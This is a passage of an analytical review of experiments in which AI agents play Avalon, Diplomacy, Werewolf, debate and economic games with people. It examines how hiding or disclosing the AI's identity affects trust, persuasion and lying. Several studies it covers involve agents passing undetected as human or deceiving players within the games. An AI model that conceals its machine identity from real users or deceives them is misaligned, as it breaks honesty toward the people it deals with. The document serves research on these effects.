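Rahimirad and colleagues used concealment in their 2025 Avalon study to compare AI agents with each other and with people. Their agent, GRAIL, combined a language model that read and wrote chat messages with a probability model that estimated each player's chance of being Evil. It approved a party only if it judged every member more likely Good than Evil, except in the first round, when it had no evidence and always approved.

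The researchers recruited 44 college students for 15 sessions. In the standard session, two students played Evil, while one student and three AI agents played Good. The students played one game with GRAIL and one with agents running OpenAI's o4-mini, and the order varied between sessions. In one session, a fourth agent replaced a student who did not turn up. The students did not know that any AI was playing, or what the study was about.

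The Good team won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini. The gap is large but, with so few games, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). After each game the students rated members of the Good team from one to five on their contribution and on how helpful their comments were. The Good students gave GRAIL's comments an average of 3.69 and o4-mini's 3.40, with only 14 ratings of each. The Evil students gave GRAIL 3.88 and o4-mini 2.95.

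No one rated a human teammate, because each game had only one human on the Good side, and that student rated only the agents. Rahimirad and colleagues nevertheless summarise these results by saying that GRAIL received higher ratings than human teammates. The comparison with people comes entirely from the Evil students, who were rating opponents and gave the Good human's comments an average of 3.57. GRAIL's lead on this question was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.035), which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the p-value to 0.07. GRAIL's lead on contribution was not significant in either test.

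Blinding was most useful for these ratings. A student who knew which players were machines might have rated them lower for being machines, or higher for doing better than expected. The researchers collected the ratings before the debriefing, so what they told the students then could not affect the marks. Some students still worked it out themselves. The researchers do not say how many, and they did not separate these students' ratings from the rest. In discussing limitations, they mention that teams of identical agents repeated themselves, which made them easy for humans to detect. A single hidden agent, like Cicero, would not have given the clue of three players who all write alike.

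The difference in wins depended less on concealment. The students were told the same things about both agents, and the researchers recorded no case of anyone explicitly telling the two apart, so any general dislike of machines should have affected both about equally. The rules also limited the agents' need for the students' trust. A party required at least four of the six votes, so three agents who distrusted it could block it without persuading anyone. They could not keep blocking forever, because Evil won if five proposals in a row failed.

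Recognising the agents could even have helped the Good team. The agents were always Good, so a Good student who identified them and noticed this would have known whom to trust. The survey after the first game, in which that student rated the three agents' contributions to the Good team, may have provided a hint. This would have affected the second game most. Because the order varied, it should not have favoured GRAIL over o4-mini, but it could have raised the win rates of both. An organiser who hides an AI should therefore also vary its role, so that players who identify the AI don't also learn which side it is on.

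### Uses and limits of a hidden player's score

An undisclosed tournament works well for ranking agents under the same conditions, as in the Avalon study, provided that players recognise the agents about equally often. It also directly estimates how an agent would perform if deployed secretly among similar people. For Cicero, those people were blitz Diplomacy players in the autumn of 2022. Meta's announcement that November gave players on the site more reason to suspect AI opponents, and the spread of chatbots has since done the same for nearly everyone. A new undisclosed league would have more suspicious players, so it would not repeat the original experiment even if Cicero stayed the same.

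Results from games in which no players were told about the AI cannot show how much a warning would have changed the score. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen games in which players knew about Cicero, but differences in the players and the format would also affect any comparison between the two studies.

A league could estimate the effect of disclosure directly by announcing the AI in a random half of its games. But people who had played in an announced game would look for a machine in the unannounced ones. To prevent this, each person would have to stay in one half throughout, and players from the two halves would have to avoid discussing their games. Meta's league relied on regulars for more than half of its human seats, so splitting them into two groups that never played each other would have made it much harder to fill the games.

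## Tournaments in which players knew an AI was present

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 Diplomacy games with the agent from Meta's league, but warned players that an AI would be present. The researchers recorded what players planned, whom they suspected and when they lied, so the games reveal much more than the league did about how people treat a machine they expect to meet. Every player received the warning, so the games can't show what effect it had.

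People took 69 of the seats in these games, and copies of Cicero took the other 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Games typically lasted fourteen movement turns, with ten minutes for each. Players also entered their planned moves and guessed which other powers were machines. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

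### Winning and persuading

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win.

Most of this advantage seems to come from tactics. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary messages, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games. The most successful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. An agent that wins through tactics can keep winning even if its opponents ignore everything it writes, so its win rate would be a poor measure of a warning's effect.

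The persuasion score, which compares planned moves with final orders, depends more directly on whether people believe the agent. People had to type in their plans, but Cicero generates a set of intended moves before it writes a message, so the researchers logged those. A program then translated the messages into moves. When the researchers checked a sample of about 4,800 messages by hand, 81% of the persuasions the program had found were real, and it had found 72% of the real ones.

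People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. The table gives the share of suggestions that succeeded.

| Who made the suggestion | To a human | To a copy of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero's suggestions to humans succeeded about half as often as suggestions from other humans. This gap reflects both the quality of the suggestions and any reluctance to listen to an apparent machine. The right-hand column may help separate the two, since Cicero presumably doesn't discount suggestions because they come from a machine. Human suggestions to Cicero succeeded only slightly more often than Cicero's suggestions to Cicero. If that small gap reflects the difference in quality, distrust would explain most of the larger gap among human recipients. But Cicero rarely followed anyone's suggestions, which left little room for a gap,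 and people may respond to good arguments that don't affect Cicero's planning program.

The success rate also doesn't account for how much Cicero wrote. Based on the numbers of seats and messages, Cicero sent each human opponent about 26 messages per game, while one human sent another about 16. Multiplying these by the 8% attempt rate and the respective success rates gives about 0.22 successes per game for each human a copy of Cicero dealt with, and about 0.27 for one human dealing with another. So although Cicero was much less persuasive per suggestion, it was only somewhat less influential per opponent. These estimates are rough. The human success rate is based on only about 180 suggestions in 24 games and could easily be several percentage points too high or too low.

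### Suspected lies and deliberate lies

Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Broken promises do not seem to explain the difference. The researchers detected broken commitments, in which a player agreed to make a move and then did not order it, in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans and 1.5% of messages between humans.

The comparison of broken commitments is less reliable than it looks, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and the hand-checked sample contained just 28 real ones. The program sometimes misread conditional promises and could not detect false offers of alliance. If it made more mistakes with people's loosely worded messages than with Cicero's, the true difference could be smaller or even reversed.

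Players were poor at detecting lies even from other humans. Senders marked 45 of their 2,276 messages to other people as lies and recipients marked 162, but they agreed on only five. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three of the 45 lies.

Players may have distrusted Cicero's messages because they thought a machine had written them, or because the messages contradicted each other or the moves on the board. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the messages by their real sender, which does not distinguish between these explanations. Their survey has the same limitation. Respondents agreed that human players communicated transparently in 45% of the 42 responses, and that AI players did in 17%.

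People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, but the published percentages exaggerate the difference. Players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero and 45 of their messages to other humans as deliberate lies. The researchers divided both numbers by 7,395, the total number of messages that humans sent to anyone, to get 3.7% and 0.6%, a ratio of about six to one. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to other humans, so they would have told it more lies in total even if they had been equally honest with both.

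To compare honesty towards the two kinds of opponent, each count needs its own denominator:

- lies to Cicero: 273 ÷ 5,151 = 5.3% of messages
- lies to humans: 45 ÷ 2,276 = 2.0% of messages

The ratio falls from about 6 to about 2.7, so people still lied to Cicero well over twice as often per message. The two denominators add up to 7,427, slightly more than the reported total, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

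Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute the extra lies told to Cicero to players' belief that it does not hold grudges. This fits Mowshowitz's argument that people who knew they were playing a bot would betray it more readily. Players may also have lied to Cicero more because it was usually ahead, and they have reason to mislead whoever threatens them most, human or not. Some may have felt less guilty about lying to a program.

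Despite the extra lies, humans broke commitments in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero, slightly less often than with each other. Perhaps many of the lies were about alliances rather than specific moves, as when a human playing Italy accepted an alliance with Cicero's Turkey and then deceived it. Such lies could lower an AI's persuasion score, because an AI that misjudges a player's intentions will probably make worse suggestions.

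### Did the players recognise Cicero?

Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such agents may be playing. They based this on the players' guesses, which they summarised with an F-score. It rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. The F-score combines precision, the share of players named as Cicero who really were Cicero, with recall, the share of Cicero's copies that were correctly named:

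F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In a game with three humans, each of them faces four copies of Cicero and two other people. A player who answers "Cicero" for everyone has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.8. The score varies with the number of humans in each game, but the average for such players would be between 0.76 and 0.81 for any mixture of two-, three- and four-human games that adds up to 69 human seats in 24 games. Players could therefore have reached about the reported final score without being able to tell humans from Cicero.

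The starting score is also close to what guessing would give. Someone who tosses a coin for each opponent has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1/2, which gives an F-score of 0.57. The rise during the game could mean that players learned to recognise Cicero, or only that they realised most of their opponents were machines and answered "Cicero" more often.

This problem arises only if the researchers scored the detection of Cicero. They describe the score as measuring how well players identified others as Cicero, which suggests they did. If they had scored the detection of humans instead, answering "human" every time would earn only 0.5, and 0.81 would be clear evidence of recognition.

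Even on the less favourable reading, players may have been good at the task. A player who is right about three-quarters of the machines and three-quarters of the humans also has an F-score of 0.8. The share of humans whom players correctly called human would distinguish this skill from indiscriminate guessing. Returning players scored higher than first-timers, whose final score was 0.77, but they may have learned from earlier games that Cicero filled most of the seats. In the survey, 29% of responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs" and 33% disagreed.

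The lies are better evidence that players could tell Cicero from humans. If players had found the two completely indistinguishable, they would have had no reason to lie to one 2.7 times as often per message as to the other. They must have responded to something about Cicero, though it may have been its strength on the board rather than signs that it was a machine.

### Why the two Cicero studies do not isolate disclosure

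It is tempting to treat the 2022 league as the undisclosed condition and the 2024 study as the forewarned one. But the two studies differed in many other ways:

| | 2022 league | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| What players knew | A general notice on the website | A warning before the game |
| Copies of Cicero per game | One | Three to five |
| Humans per game | Six | Two to four |
| Time for each round | Five minutes | Ten minutes |
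| Players | Members of an online league | Paid recruits from Diplomacy forums, some of whom returned |
| Extra tasks | None during play | Entering plans, marking lies, guessing who was a machine |
| Public knowledge of Cicero | Meta had not announced it | Meta had announced it and released its code |
| Main measure | Share of the score, based on supply centres | Persuasion, lies, broken commitments and wins |

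Some of these differences could easily hide an effect of the warning. A player who refuses to work with machines has five possible allies in a game with one AI, but only one in a game with two humans and five copies of Cicero. People in the 2024 games therefore had to cooperate with machines, which may have made Cicero more persuasive than it would have been as the only announced AI.

Other differences would have had the opposite effect. Asking players to judge every message as true or false, and repeatedly asking them which opponents were machines, probably made them more suspicious. Ten-minute turns gave them more time to notice contradictions. By then a player could also have read about Cicero's weaknesses or learned them in an earlier game.

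The studies also lack a common outcome, which is a more basic obstacle to comparing them. The league did not record what its human players planned before each round of talk, so there is no persuasion rate to compare with the other study's 10.9%. Both studies report success on the board, but with different scoring and different numbers of AI players. Cicero kept winning, but these differences would have made even a large drop in its wins hard to interpret.

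The comparison within the 2024 study, 10.9% against 21.1%, avoids these problems because both rates come from the same games. It measures the effect of the opponent on players who had been warned that an AI was present, including the effect of anything they inferred from Cicero's messages. In the mixture formula, Cicero's rate is an average over players who recognised it and players who did not, in unknown proportions.

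### How suspicion spreads between players

Players can also discover an AI without being told, as some students did in the undisclosed debate games run by Flamino and colleagues. The researchers did not tell students whether any agents had been playing until the students had submitted a final survey. They named players after colours to avoid suggesting that all of them were human. The accusations players made in these games are evidence of how suspicion starts and what players do next.

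In 13 of the 21 conversations in which a student accused an agent, the agent's behaviour prompted the accusation. Several agents wrote long, formal messages or repeated their own phrases. Others greeted the student again mid-conversation, replied to themselves, or left abruptly when they reached a fixed message limit. Developers could fix many of these faults, so the number of accusations is a poor guide to how often students would recognise a better-built agent.

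In the other eight conversations, the student was already suspicious, which the researchers call "hunting". These students had talked to an agent before or had heard about the agents from someone else, and they often began by asking the next player whether it was an AI. A single fault can therefore expose one agent and also lead the student to question others, including some that have made no mistakes. Hunting can also affect human players, and one student in an all-human game wrongly accused another player of being an AI.

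Students also warned each other about the agents. Suspicion spread in six of the 30 conversations between two students in the mixed games. The warnings did not reach everyone, probably because there were fewer than two such conversations per mixed game. In Avalon and Werewolf, by contrast, discussion is public, so one accusation reaches all the players at once. Since chats here were private, an agent that a student had exposed in one conversation could pass as human in the next.

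The researchers tried to measure how identifying an agent affected later behaviour by comparing the conversations of students involved in these incidents before and after the agent was exposed. The estimated odds that a student would change their mind fell by 71%, but the data covered only 91 observations from 18 students. The 95% interval ran from a 97% fall to almost a doubling, so the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The comparison would be difficult to interpret even with more data, because people may be less willing to change their minds late in a debate whatever they know about their opponents.

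A rough calculation suggests that open recognition was not the main reason the agents persuaded so few people. In the mixed games, students changed their minds after only four of 134 completed conversations with agents. In all-human games, they did so after 32 of 250, or about 13%. If no agent persuaded the 14 students who identified one at any point in the game, and the other 31 active students responded to agents as they would have to people, those 31 would have changed their minds in about 12 of their roughly 92 conversations. The actual total was four, so weaker arguments or suspicions that students kept to themselves must also have reduced the agents' success.

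The survey results were similar. Students named the most and least convincing player before they learned that AI agents had been playing. They chose an agent as most convincing 18 times out of 42. Random choices would have produced about 27, since agents made up most of the other players in these games. Students chose an agent as least convincing 31 times, only slightly more than expected by chance. They also did not avoid agents when choosing whom to talk to.

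### A known machine in Werewolf

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent against 160 people and reported that these participants knew which players were AI. The consent form told participants that they would play with an AI agent and that it might make dishonest statements to achieve its objectives. The paper does not describe how the researchers identified the AI to participants in each game. An example of the players' screen labels players only by number and does not mark them as human or AI.

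Each game had two werewolves and five players on the village side. The agent used a language model to propose several things to say or do, and a separately trained program chose among them. In the main test, 140 people formed 20 teams of seven. Each team played 30 games in random order. Ten were all-human, ten had this agent in place of one person, and ten had a simpler agent that used only the language model.

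| Player among six humans | Wins as a werewolf | Wins on the village side |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66% | 38% |
| Xu and colleagues' agent | 67% | 36% |
| Simpler agent | 54% | 29% |

The werewolf column is the closest of these to a manipulation score. The main agent won about as often as a human in the same position, even though the other players knew it was a machine. If people had routinely voted out the AI because they distrusted it, its win rate as a werewolf should have been lower. Both agents had the same label, so the 13-point gap between them is an estimate of the effect of changing the opponent while keeping the description the same. Each figure comes from about 100 games and has a margin of error of several points, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

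The result does not show that the label was harmless, because no group played the same agent without knowing it was an AI. The agent may have played well enough to offset a disadvantage from the label, and it might have won more than 67% of its games if people had thought it was human. Each AI werewolf also had a human partner, and the two won or lost together. A skilled partner could win after the other players had voted out the AI, which would hide some of the label's effect.

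*Hidden in Plain Text* also notes that players in these games spoke in turns, which may favour language models and is unlike normal human conversation. An agent that speaks in turn doesn't have to judge when to join a discussion or answer a sudden accusation while others are still talking. The timing of its messages also can't reveal that it is an AI, although this matters less when players already know.

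The other 20 participants each played ten games with six copies of the main agent. They won 67% of their games as werewolves and 28% on the village side. When another copy of the agent took the human's place, it won 70% and 30%. People evidently played about as well as the agent when they knew every other player was a machine. But none of these games included a second human, so the results don't show whether participants would have treated a human differently.

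### AI players on the deceiving side in Avalon

*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, randomly varied how many AI agents were on the Evil team, which has to deceive the other players, in games of Avalon with human participants. Evil teams that included AI did far worse than all-human ones, and the team that paired one human with one AI did worst. The abstract does not describe what participants were told about the AI players, so the study can't be classified as undisclosed, forewarned or labelled.

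If players could recognise the agents, the choice of roles may have made the losses worse. The experiment varied the number of AI players only on the Evil team, so if everyone on the Good team was human, any player who spotted a machine had also identified a member of the Evil team. Rahimirad and colleagues put AI agents only on the Good team, where recognising one could have helped its side. The team the machines were on, as well as how well they played, may therefore partly explain why these agents succeeded and those in *Secret Robot* failed.

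Recognition alone does not easily explain why the mixed team did worst, because a team of two AI agents gives the Good players two machines to find and should be more vulnerable. Poor coordination is another possible cause. Evil players have to support each other's stories without making the connection obvious, which may be harder for a person and a language model than for two players of the same kind. Randomly telling some groups about the AI, and placing AI players on both teams, would help separate these explanations.

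## Two-player experiments that vary the label

The organisers of the Diplomacy, Avalon and Werewolf games gave all their players the same information, so those games can't show how people would have treated the same AI under a different description. Researchers have varied the description in simpler two-player games. In three of these experiments, players choose an option or raise a bid and never exchange messages, so the AI cannot argue and has few ways to reveal that it is an AI. The experiments measure how far people cooperate with, trust or bid against a supposed machine. They come much closer than the tournaments to separating the opponent effect from the information effect, but they do not measure deception.

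### Bots presented as people

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran their repeated prisoner's dilemma on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, in December 2017 and January 2018. Each of the 698 participants played at least 50 rounds with one partner, either a person or a bot. The bots used an algorithm called S++, which can learn to play well against a new partner within a few rounds. It rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers misled some participants about whether their partner was a person or a bot, so they could observe all four combinations of partner and label.

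Averaged over both labels, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. Cooperation with bots was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers revealed that they were bots. The article plots the four groups' cooperation over the 50 rounds but doesn't print their averages. These can be roughly estimated from the overall rates, the group sizes and the ten-point drop, assuming that the "bot" label also lowered cooperation with human partners by ten points.

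| Partner | Label says human | Label says bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 46% | about 36% |
| Bot | about 51% | about 41% |

On these figures, people would rank above the bot in a tournament with truthful labels, by 46% to 41%. If every player passed as human, the bot would rank above people, by 51% to 46%. The bot's play raised its rate by five points compared with human play, but labelling it as a bot lowered that rate by ten. The organisers' choice of design would therefore determine which player looked better at drawing out cooperation.

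Participants cooperated less with supposed bots throughout the 50 rounds, and the gap did not change significantly as they gained experience of their partner. The exception was the first round, where the label made no significant difference. In the second round, the odds of cooperating were about 60% higher with a supposed human, and in the third about 50% higher, after adjusting for how often the partner had cooperated so far. If the label worked through prejudice alone, its effect should have been largest in the first round, before the partner had done anything. But the first-round estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as the third-round estimate.

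Talal Rahwan, one of the study's senior authors, said in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice." A less discouraging explanation is possible, because the algorithm did not treat the two groups alike. S++ keeps an aspiration level, the payoff it expects from a partner. This level starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and falls when the partner defects. As it falls, the bot tries less often to reach mutual cooperation. The level fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, so their early suspicion may have made the bot less cooperative, which in turn gave them a reason to stay suspicious. The ten-point drop includes any effect of this feedback. Testing whether experience alone can reduce the bias would require a bot that plays the same way whatever its partner expects.

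The researchers showed 190 participants the label and also advised them to treat the bot as a human. These participants cooperated about as much as those who saw only the label. The advice was plausible, since participants who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

After the game, participants had to recall what the researchers had told them about their partner. Ten could not, and the researchers excluded them and their partners. This question tested memory, not belief, so someone who read "human" but did not believe it would have stayed in the sample. If many participants disbelieved the labels, the effect of believing that a partner is a bot could be larger than ten points.

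The lack of conversation also limits how far the result applies to language models. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 with no communication, a chat before the first round of each game, or a chat before every round. Communication was the main influence on cooperation with the AI, and a single exchange was enough to have this effect. Another group chatted with a fellow participant before every round, but comparing this group with those facing GPT-5.2 changes both the opponent and anything players knew about it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the ten-point label effect would remain if the bot could talk.

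### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

People may give less to a machine because it has no use for money. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues removed this reason by having ChatGPT decide on behalf of a real participant, who received the winnings. Of the 3,552 people in the study, 2,905 played the games and 647 only judged which decisions came from the AI.

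The participants played five games, each a single, unrepeated decision. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. In the trust game, the first player can send two points to the second player. The researchers triple the points, and the second player decides how many of the six to return. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone earns the least, so defecting is the safe choice. In the coordination game, both players try to pick the same planet from a list of five.

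In the open conditions, each participant gave two answers for every situation, one in case the partner decided and one in case ChatGPT decided for the partner. The researchers used whichever answer applied, so they did not have to lie to anyone. People were less generous, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT decided:

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
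| Returns to a partner who sent money (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offers in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Participants received no feedback between games, so ChatGPT's actual choices could not influence them. The differences are therefore due to what they expected of ChatGPT or how they felt about it, which makes this a cleaner measure of the information effect than 50 rounds with an algorithm that adapts. In an earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) estimated the lost earnings by matching people's answers to one another. Two people who both acted as if they faced ChatGPT would earn about 6% less on average than two who acted as if they faced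 a person. The loss ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

The distrust was only partly mistaken. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, a person who defected against it earned five points when cooperating would have earned eight. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earned eight and cooperating five, so a selfish player who correctly predicted its choice would have defected. In the trust game, ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little when they trusted it, so it was sensible to send it less money. An information effect can therefore include sound judgement as well as prejudice, and an organiser who hides that an opponent is an AI removes both.

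Nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, but this did not significantly reduce the losses. Having ChatGPT's choices reflect the partner's answers to seven personality questions did not help either. However, the researchers used an early version of ChatGPT, and people who use current models every day may expect something different from them.

### When players don't know who decided

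In the opaque condition, partners could secretly delegate decisions to ChatGPT, so the participant gave one answer without knowing whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding for the partner. Dvorak and colleagues summarised each person's decisions in a payoff index, which is higher for choices that tend to raise the players' earnings. When the computer randomly determined whether ChatGPT took over, the index was 0.69 towards people and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. Towards an unknown partner it was 0.71. Uncertainty therefore did not reduce cooperation, and in every game people treated the unknown partner much as they treated a human.

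They did not do this because they had ruled out the AI. On a scale from zero to four, they rated their expectation that others would delegate at 2.86 on average. In fact, partners delegated 41% of their decisions when they could hide it. When partners could delegate only openly, the index was 0.71 towards those who had decided for themselves and 0.63 towards those who had delegated. If people facing an unknown partner had balanced these two reactions according to the actual odds, their index would have been about

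0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63 = 0.68

The observed value of 0.71 is about 0.03 higher, a larger gap than chance would easily produce with around 500 people in each group. People seem to have given an unknown partner the full benefit of the doubt.

The question format may also explain the difference. In the open conditions, participants answered for a person and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have suggested that the two answers should differ. Participants with an unknown partner answered only once. If the paired questions created much of the difference, open use of AI would do less harm in ordinary life than the table suggests, and uncertainty would seem harmless only because those participants had no comparison to make. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling another group only that ChatGPT would decide and having them answer once.

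This result is the closest two-player counterpart to a forewarned tournament. Players behaved normally when they were unsure about their partner, which suggests that a warning should hardly affect the score as long as players stay unsure. In these games they couldn't resolve their doubt, because the unknown partner never wrote anything. In the forewarned Diplomacy games of Wongkamjan and colleagues, players had three hours of messages to examine, and they lied more to the machines than to each other.

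### True descriptions in an auction

Ferraz and Houf avoided false labels and also compared several ways of describing an AI. Their 1,395 participants formed 1,033 pairs, some of which included an AI player. Each pair bid for a prize of 100 points in 30 rounds of an all-pay auction. Bids rose in steps of five, and a round usually ended when the player who was behind gave up. Because the loser also pays, a player who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 points by giving up, but only five by bidding 105 and winning. The opponent then faces the same choice, so bids can climb far beyond the value of the prize.

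The two AI agents learned from about 104,000 actions by pairs of people. One learned to imitate typical bidding. The other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well, and the researchers described it to participants as "an AI trained to play optimally". This was true of its training, but it did not play optimally in any mathematical sense. Each participant read one of nine descriptions. The table gives the number of pairs for each combination of description and actual opponent, with a dash where the description would have been a lie.

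| Description of the opponent | Human | Imitating agent | Optimising agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| A human | 206 | – | – |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | – | 52 | – |
| An AI trained to play optimally | – | – | 55 |
| Human or imitating AI, even chance | 28 | 59 | – |
| Human or optimising AI, even chance | 27 | – | 59 |
| Imitating or optimising AI, even chance | – | 54 | 55 |
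| Human or AI, even chance | 52 | 60 | 58 |
| An AI | – | 55 | 53 |

Ten of the 27 combinations are empty. To estimate both effects anyway, the researchers used a regression equation, which describes each pair's result as a sum of separate influences:

Yᵢ = α + β′Actualᵢ + γ′Infoᵢ + εᵢ

- Yᵢ is the average closing price of pair i over its 30 rounds.
- α is the typical price for two people who read only that they faced "an opponent".
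- Actualᵢ consists of two yes-or-no variables for whether the opponent was really the imitating or the optimising agent. Their coefficients, β, are the opponent effects.
- Infoᵢ consists of four yes-or-no variables for whether the description named a human, an imitating AI, an optimising AI or simply an AI. Their coefficients, γ, are the information effects.
- εᵢ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

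The researchers fitted the equation to the median price because a few pairs escalated wildly and would have dominated an average. About 14% of pairs averaged more than the prize was worth. The estimated median price for two people who knew nothing about each other was 56.2 points.

The estimates are possible despite the table's empty cells because groups within a column can be compared. No participant faced the imitating agent after reading "a human", but 59 faced it after reading that it might be a human or an imitating AI, and 52 faced it after reading only about the imitating AI. Comparing these two groups gives some evidence of how mentioning a human affects people who are bidding against a machine. The equation combines many such comparisons.

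The estimates below imply that a machine presented with certainty as a human would lead to a median price of 53.6 points. No participant was in that situation, so the figure depends entirely on the assumption that a description has the same effect whether the opponent is a human or a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues made a similar assumption in their main statistical model, but they used false labels to cover all four combinations of opponent and description, so their data could be used to check it.

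### What moved the price

With a prize of 100 points, one point is 1% of the prize's value. Describing the opponent as human or possibly human raised the median price by 6.7 points (95% interval 1.0 to 12.3). Describing it as an optimising machine lowered the median price by 8.8 points (1.8 to 15.8), a difference of 15.5 points between the two descriptions. Describing it as a plain "AI" changed the price by −3.2 points and as an imitating AI by +0.3, but neither effect was statistically detectable.

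The descriptions mainly affected unforced bids. Players could raise their own bid while already ahead, and they did so more often after reading about a human and less often after reading about an optimising machine. How often they answered an opponent's bid hardly changed. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a possible human opponent makes players more competitive, whereas competing against an optimal player seems futile. They call this analysis exploratory, and the bids alone can't confirm their explanation.

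Facing either agent lowered the median price by 9.3 points compared with facing a person. The drop seems to have come from the agents' side of the bidding, because people's own contribution to the price was about the same against agents and humans. People did bid differently against the agents, answering their bids less often and raising their own leading bids more often. They had little choice, since the agents never gave up when they were only one step behind, so a person could win a round only by getting further ahead.

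The effect of the opponent also changed direction during the session. In the first round, the median closing price was about 75 points with an agent and 47 between two people. By the third or fourth round, prices with agents had fallen below those between people and stayed there. A single-round experiment would have led to the conclusion that machines make bidding fiercer.

Despite the lower prices, both players finished with positive earnings in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Some pairs of people settle into taking turns winning at low prices without communicating. Both players finished ahead in only 28 of the 206 pairs that supplied the training data, so the agents had few such examples to learn from. An AI built for cooperation might do much better, but the information effects depend less on how these particular agents played.

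### Guesses that contradict the label

After the last round, participants earned £0.15 if they correctly guessed whether their opponent had been a human or an AI.

| Actual opponent | Guessed human | Guessed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 239 (33.0%) | 485 (67.0%) |
| Imitating agent | 32 (9.5%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Optimising agent | 33 (9.9%) | 302 (90.1%) |

Of the participants who faced an agent, 90% guessed "AI", but so did two-thirds of those who faced a human. Overall, 78% guessed that they had faced a machine, although only 48% had. Even among participants whom the instructions had told they would certainly face a human, 61.4% guessed "AI". The rate among everyone else who faced a human, calculated from the table, was about 74%, so the instructions seem to have persuaded some people, but most disbelieved them by the end of the auction.

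Ferraz and Houf conclude that the label effects do not require people to believe that their opponent is human. This counts against the idea that a label works by changing belief, but doesn't refute it. If people believed the label at first and stopped believing it later, the effect of naming a human should have shrunk over the rounds. The round-by-round estimates show no clear decline, though they are noisy. A yes-or-no guess also doesn't record how sure people are. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of a machine and someone who is certain of it both answer "AI", but the first has more reason to bid as if playing a person.

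The remaining possibility is that the description changes what kind of contest people expect, whether or not they believe it describes their opponent. They may expect a duel when they read "a human" and a hopeless contest when they read "trained to play optimally". The label would then affect play other than through beliefs about the opponent, which would violate the exclusion restriction, so the label effects could not be used to estimate the effect of recognising a machine. Asking people during the auction what they believe about their opponent would help to show which explanation is right.

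### Twelve sessions

Ferraz and Houf assigned treatments in the auction experiment to whole sessions rather than to individual participants, a weakness that the sample of 1,033 pairs can't remedy. Each treatment combined a description with the opponents it could refer to, and ran as its own session on the recruitment website Prolific. The twelve sessions took place between 10 February and 22 March 2026. If the people who joined one session bid more aggressively for some unrelated reason, this would appear in the equation as an effect of the description they had read.

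The order of the sessions makes this a practical concern. The session with "a human" ran first because the AI agents had to learn from it, and it supplied 206 of the 549 pairs whose description mentioned a human. All the sessions that mentioned an optimising machine ran in the last block, from 19 to 22 March. Some sessions in that block used other descriptions, which helps to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the date. The researchers used the same study listing, eligibility rules and payment throughout. Participants couldn't see their treatment before they joined, so they couldn't choose a session by its description.

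Even so, the published intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each pair as independent and ignore differences between sessions. The lower end of the interval for naming a human is only one point above zero, and a small difference between sessions could account for that margin. The researchers also tested four descriptions, and a standard correction for multiple tests would raise the p-values for the human and optimising descriptions from 0.021 and 0.013 to slightly above 0.05. The evidence for a difference between those two descriptions is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002, although it too would be less certain if sessions differed.

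### "AI" or the description of the AI

The words "bot" and "ChatGPT" clearly reduced cooperation in the earlier experiments, but a plain "AI" had no detectable effect on bidding in the auction. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from what each experiment used for comparison. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues and Dvorak and colleagues compared a machine with a human, whereas the auction's −3.2 points is the difference between "an AI" and an uninformative description. According to the same equation, replacing "a human" with "an AI" would lower the price by 6.7 + 3.2 = 9.9 points, slightly more than the effect of naming an optimising machine. Ferraz and Houf do not report an interval for this difference, but it does not support the view that the plain label is harmless.

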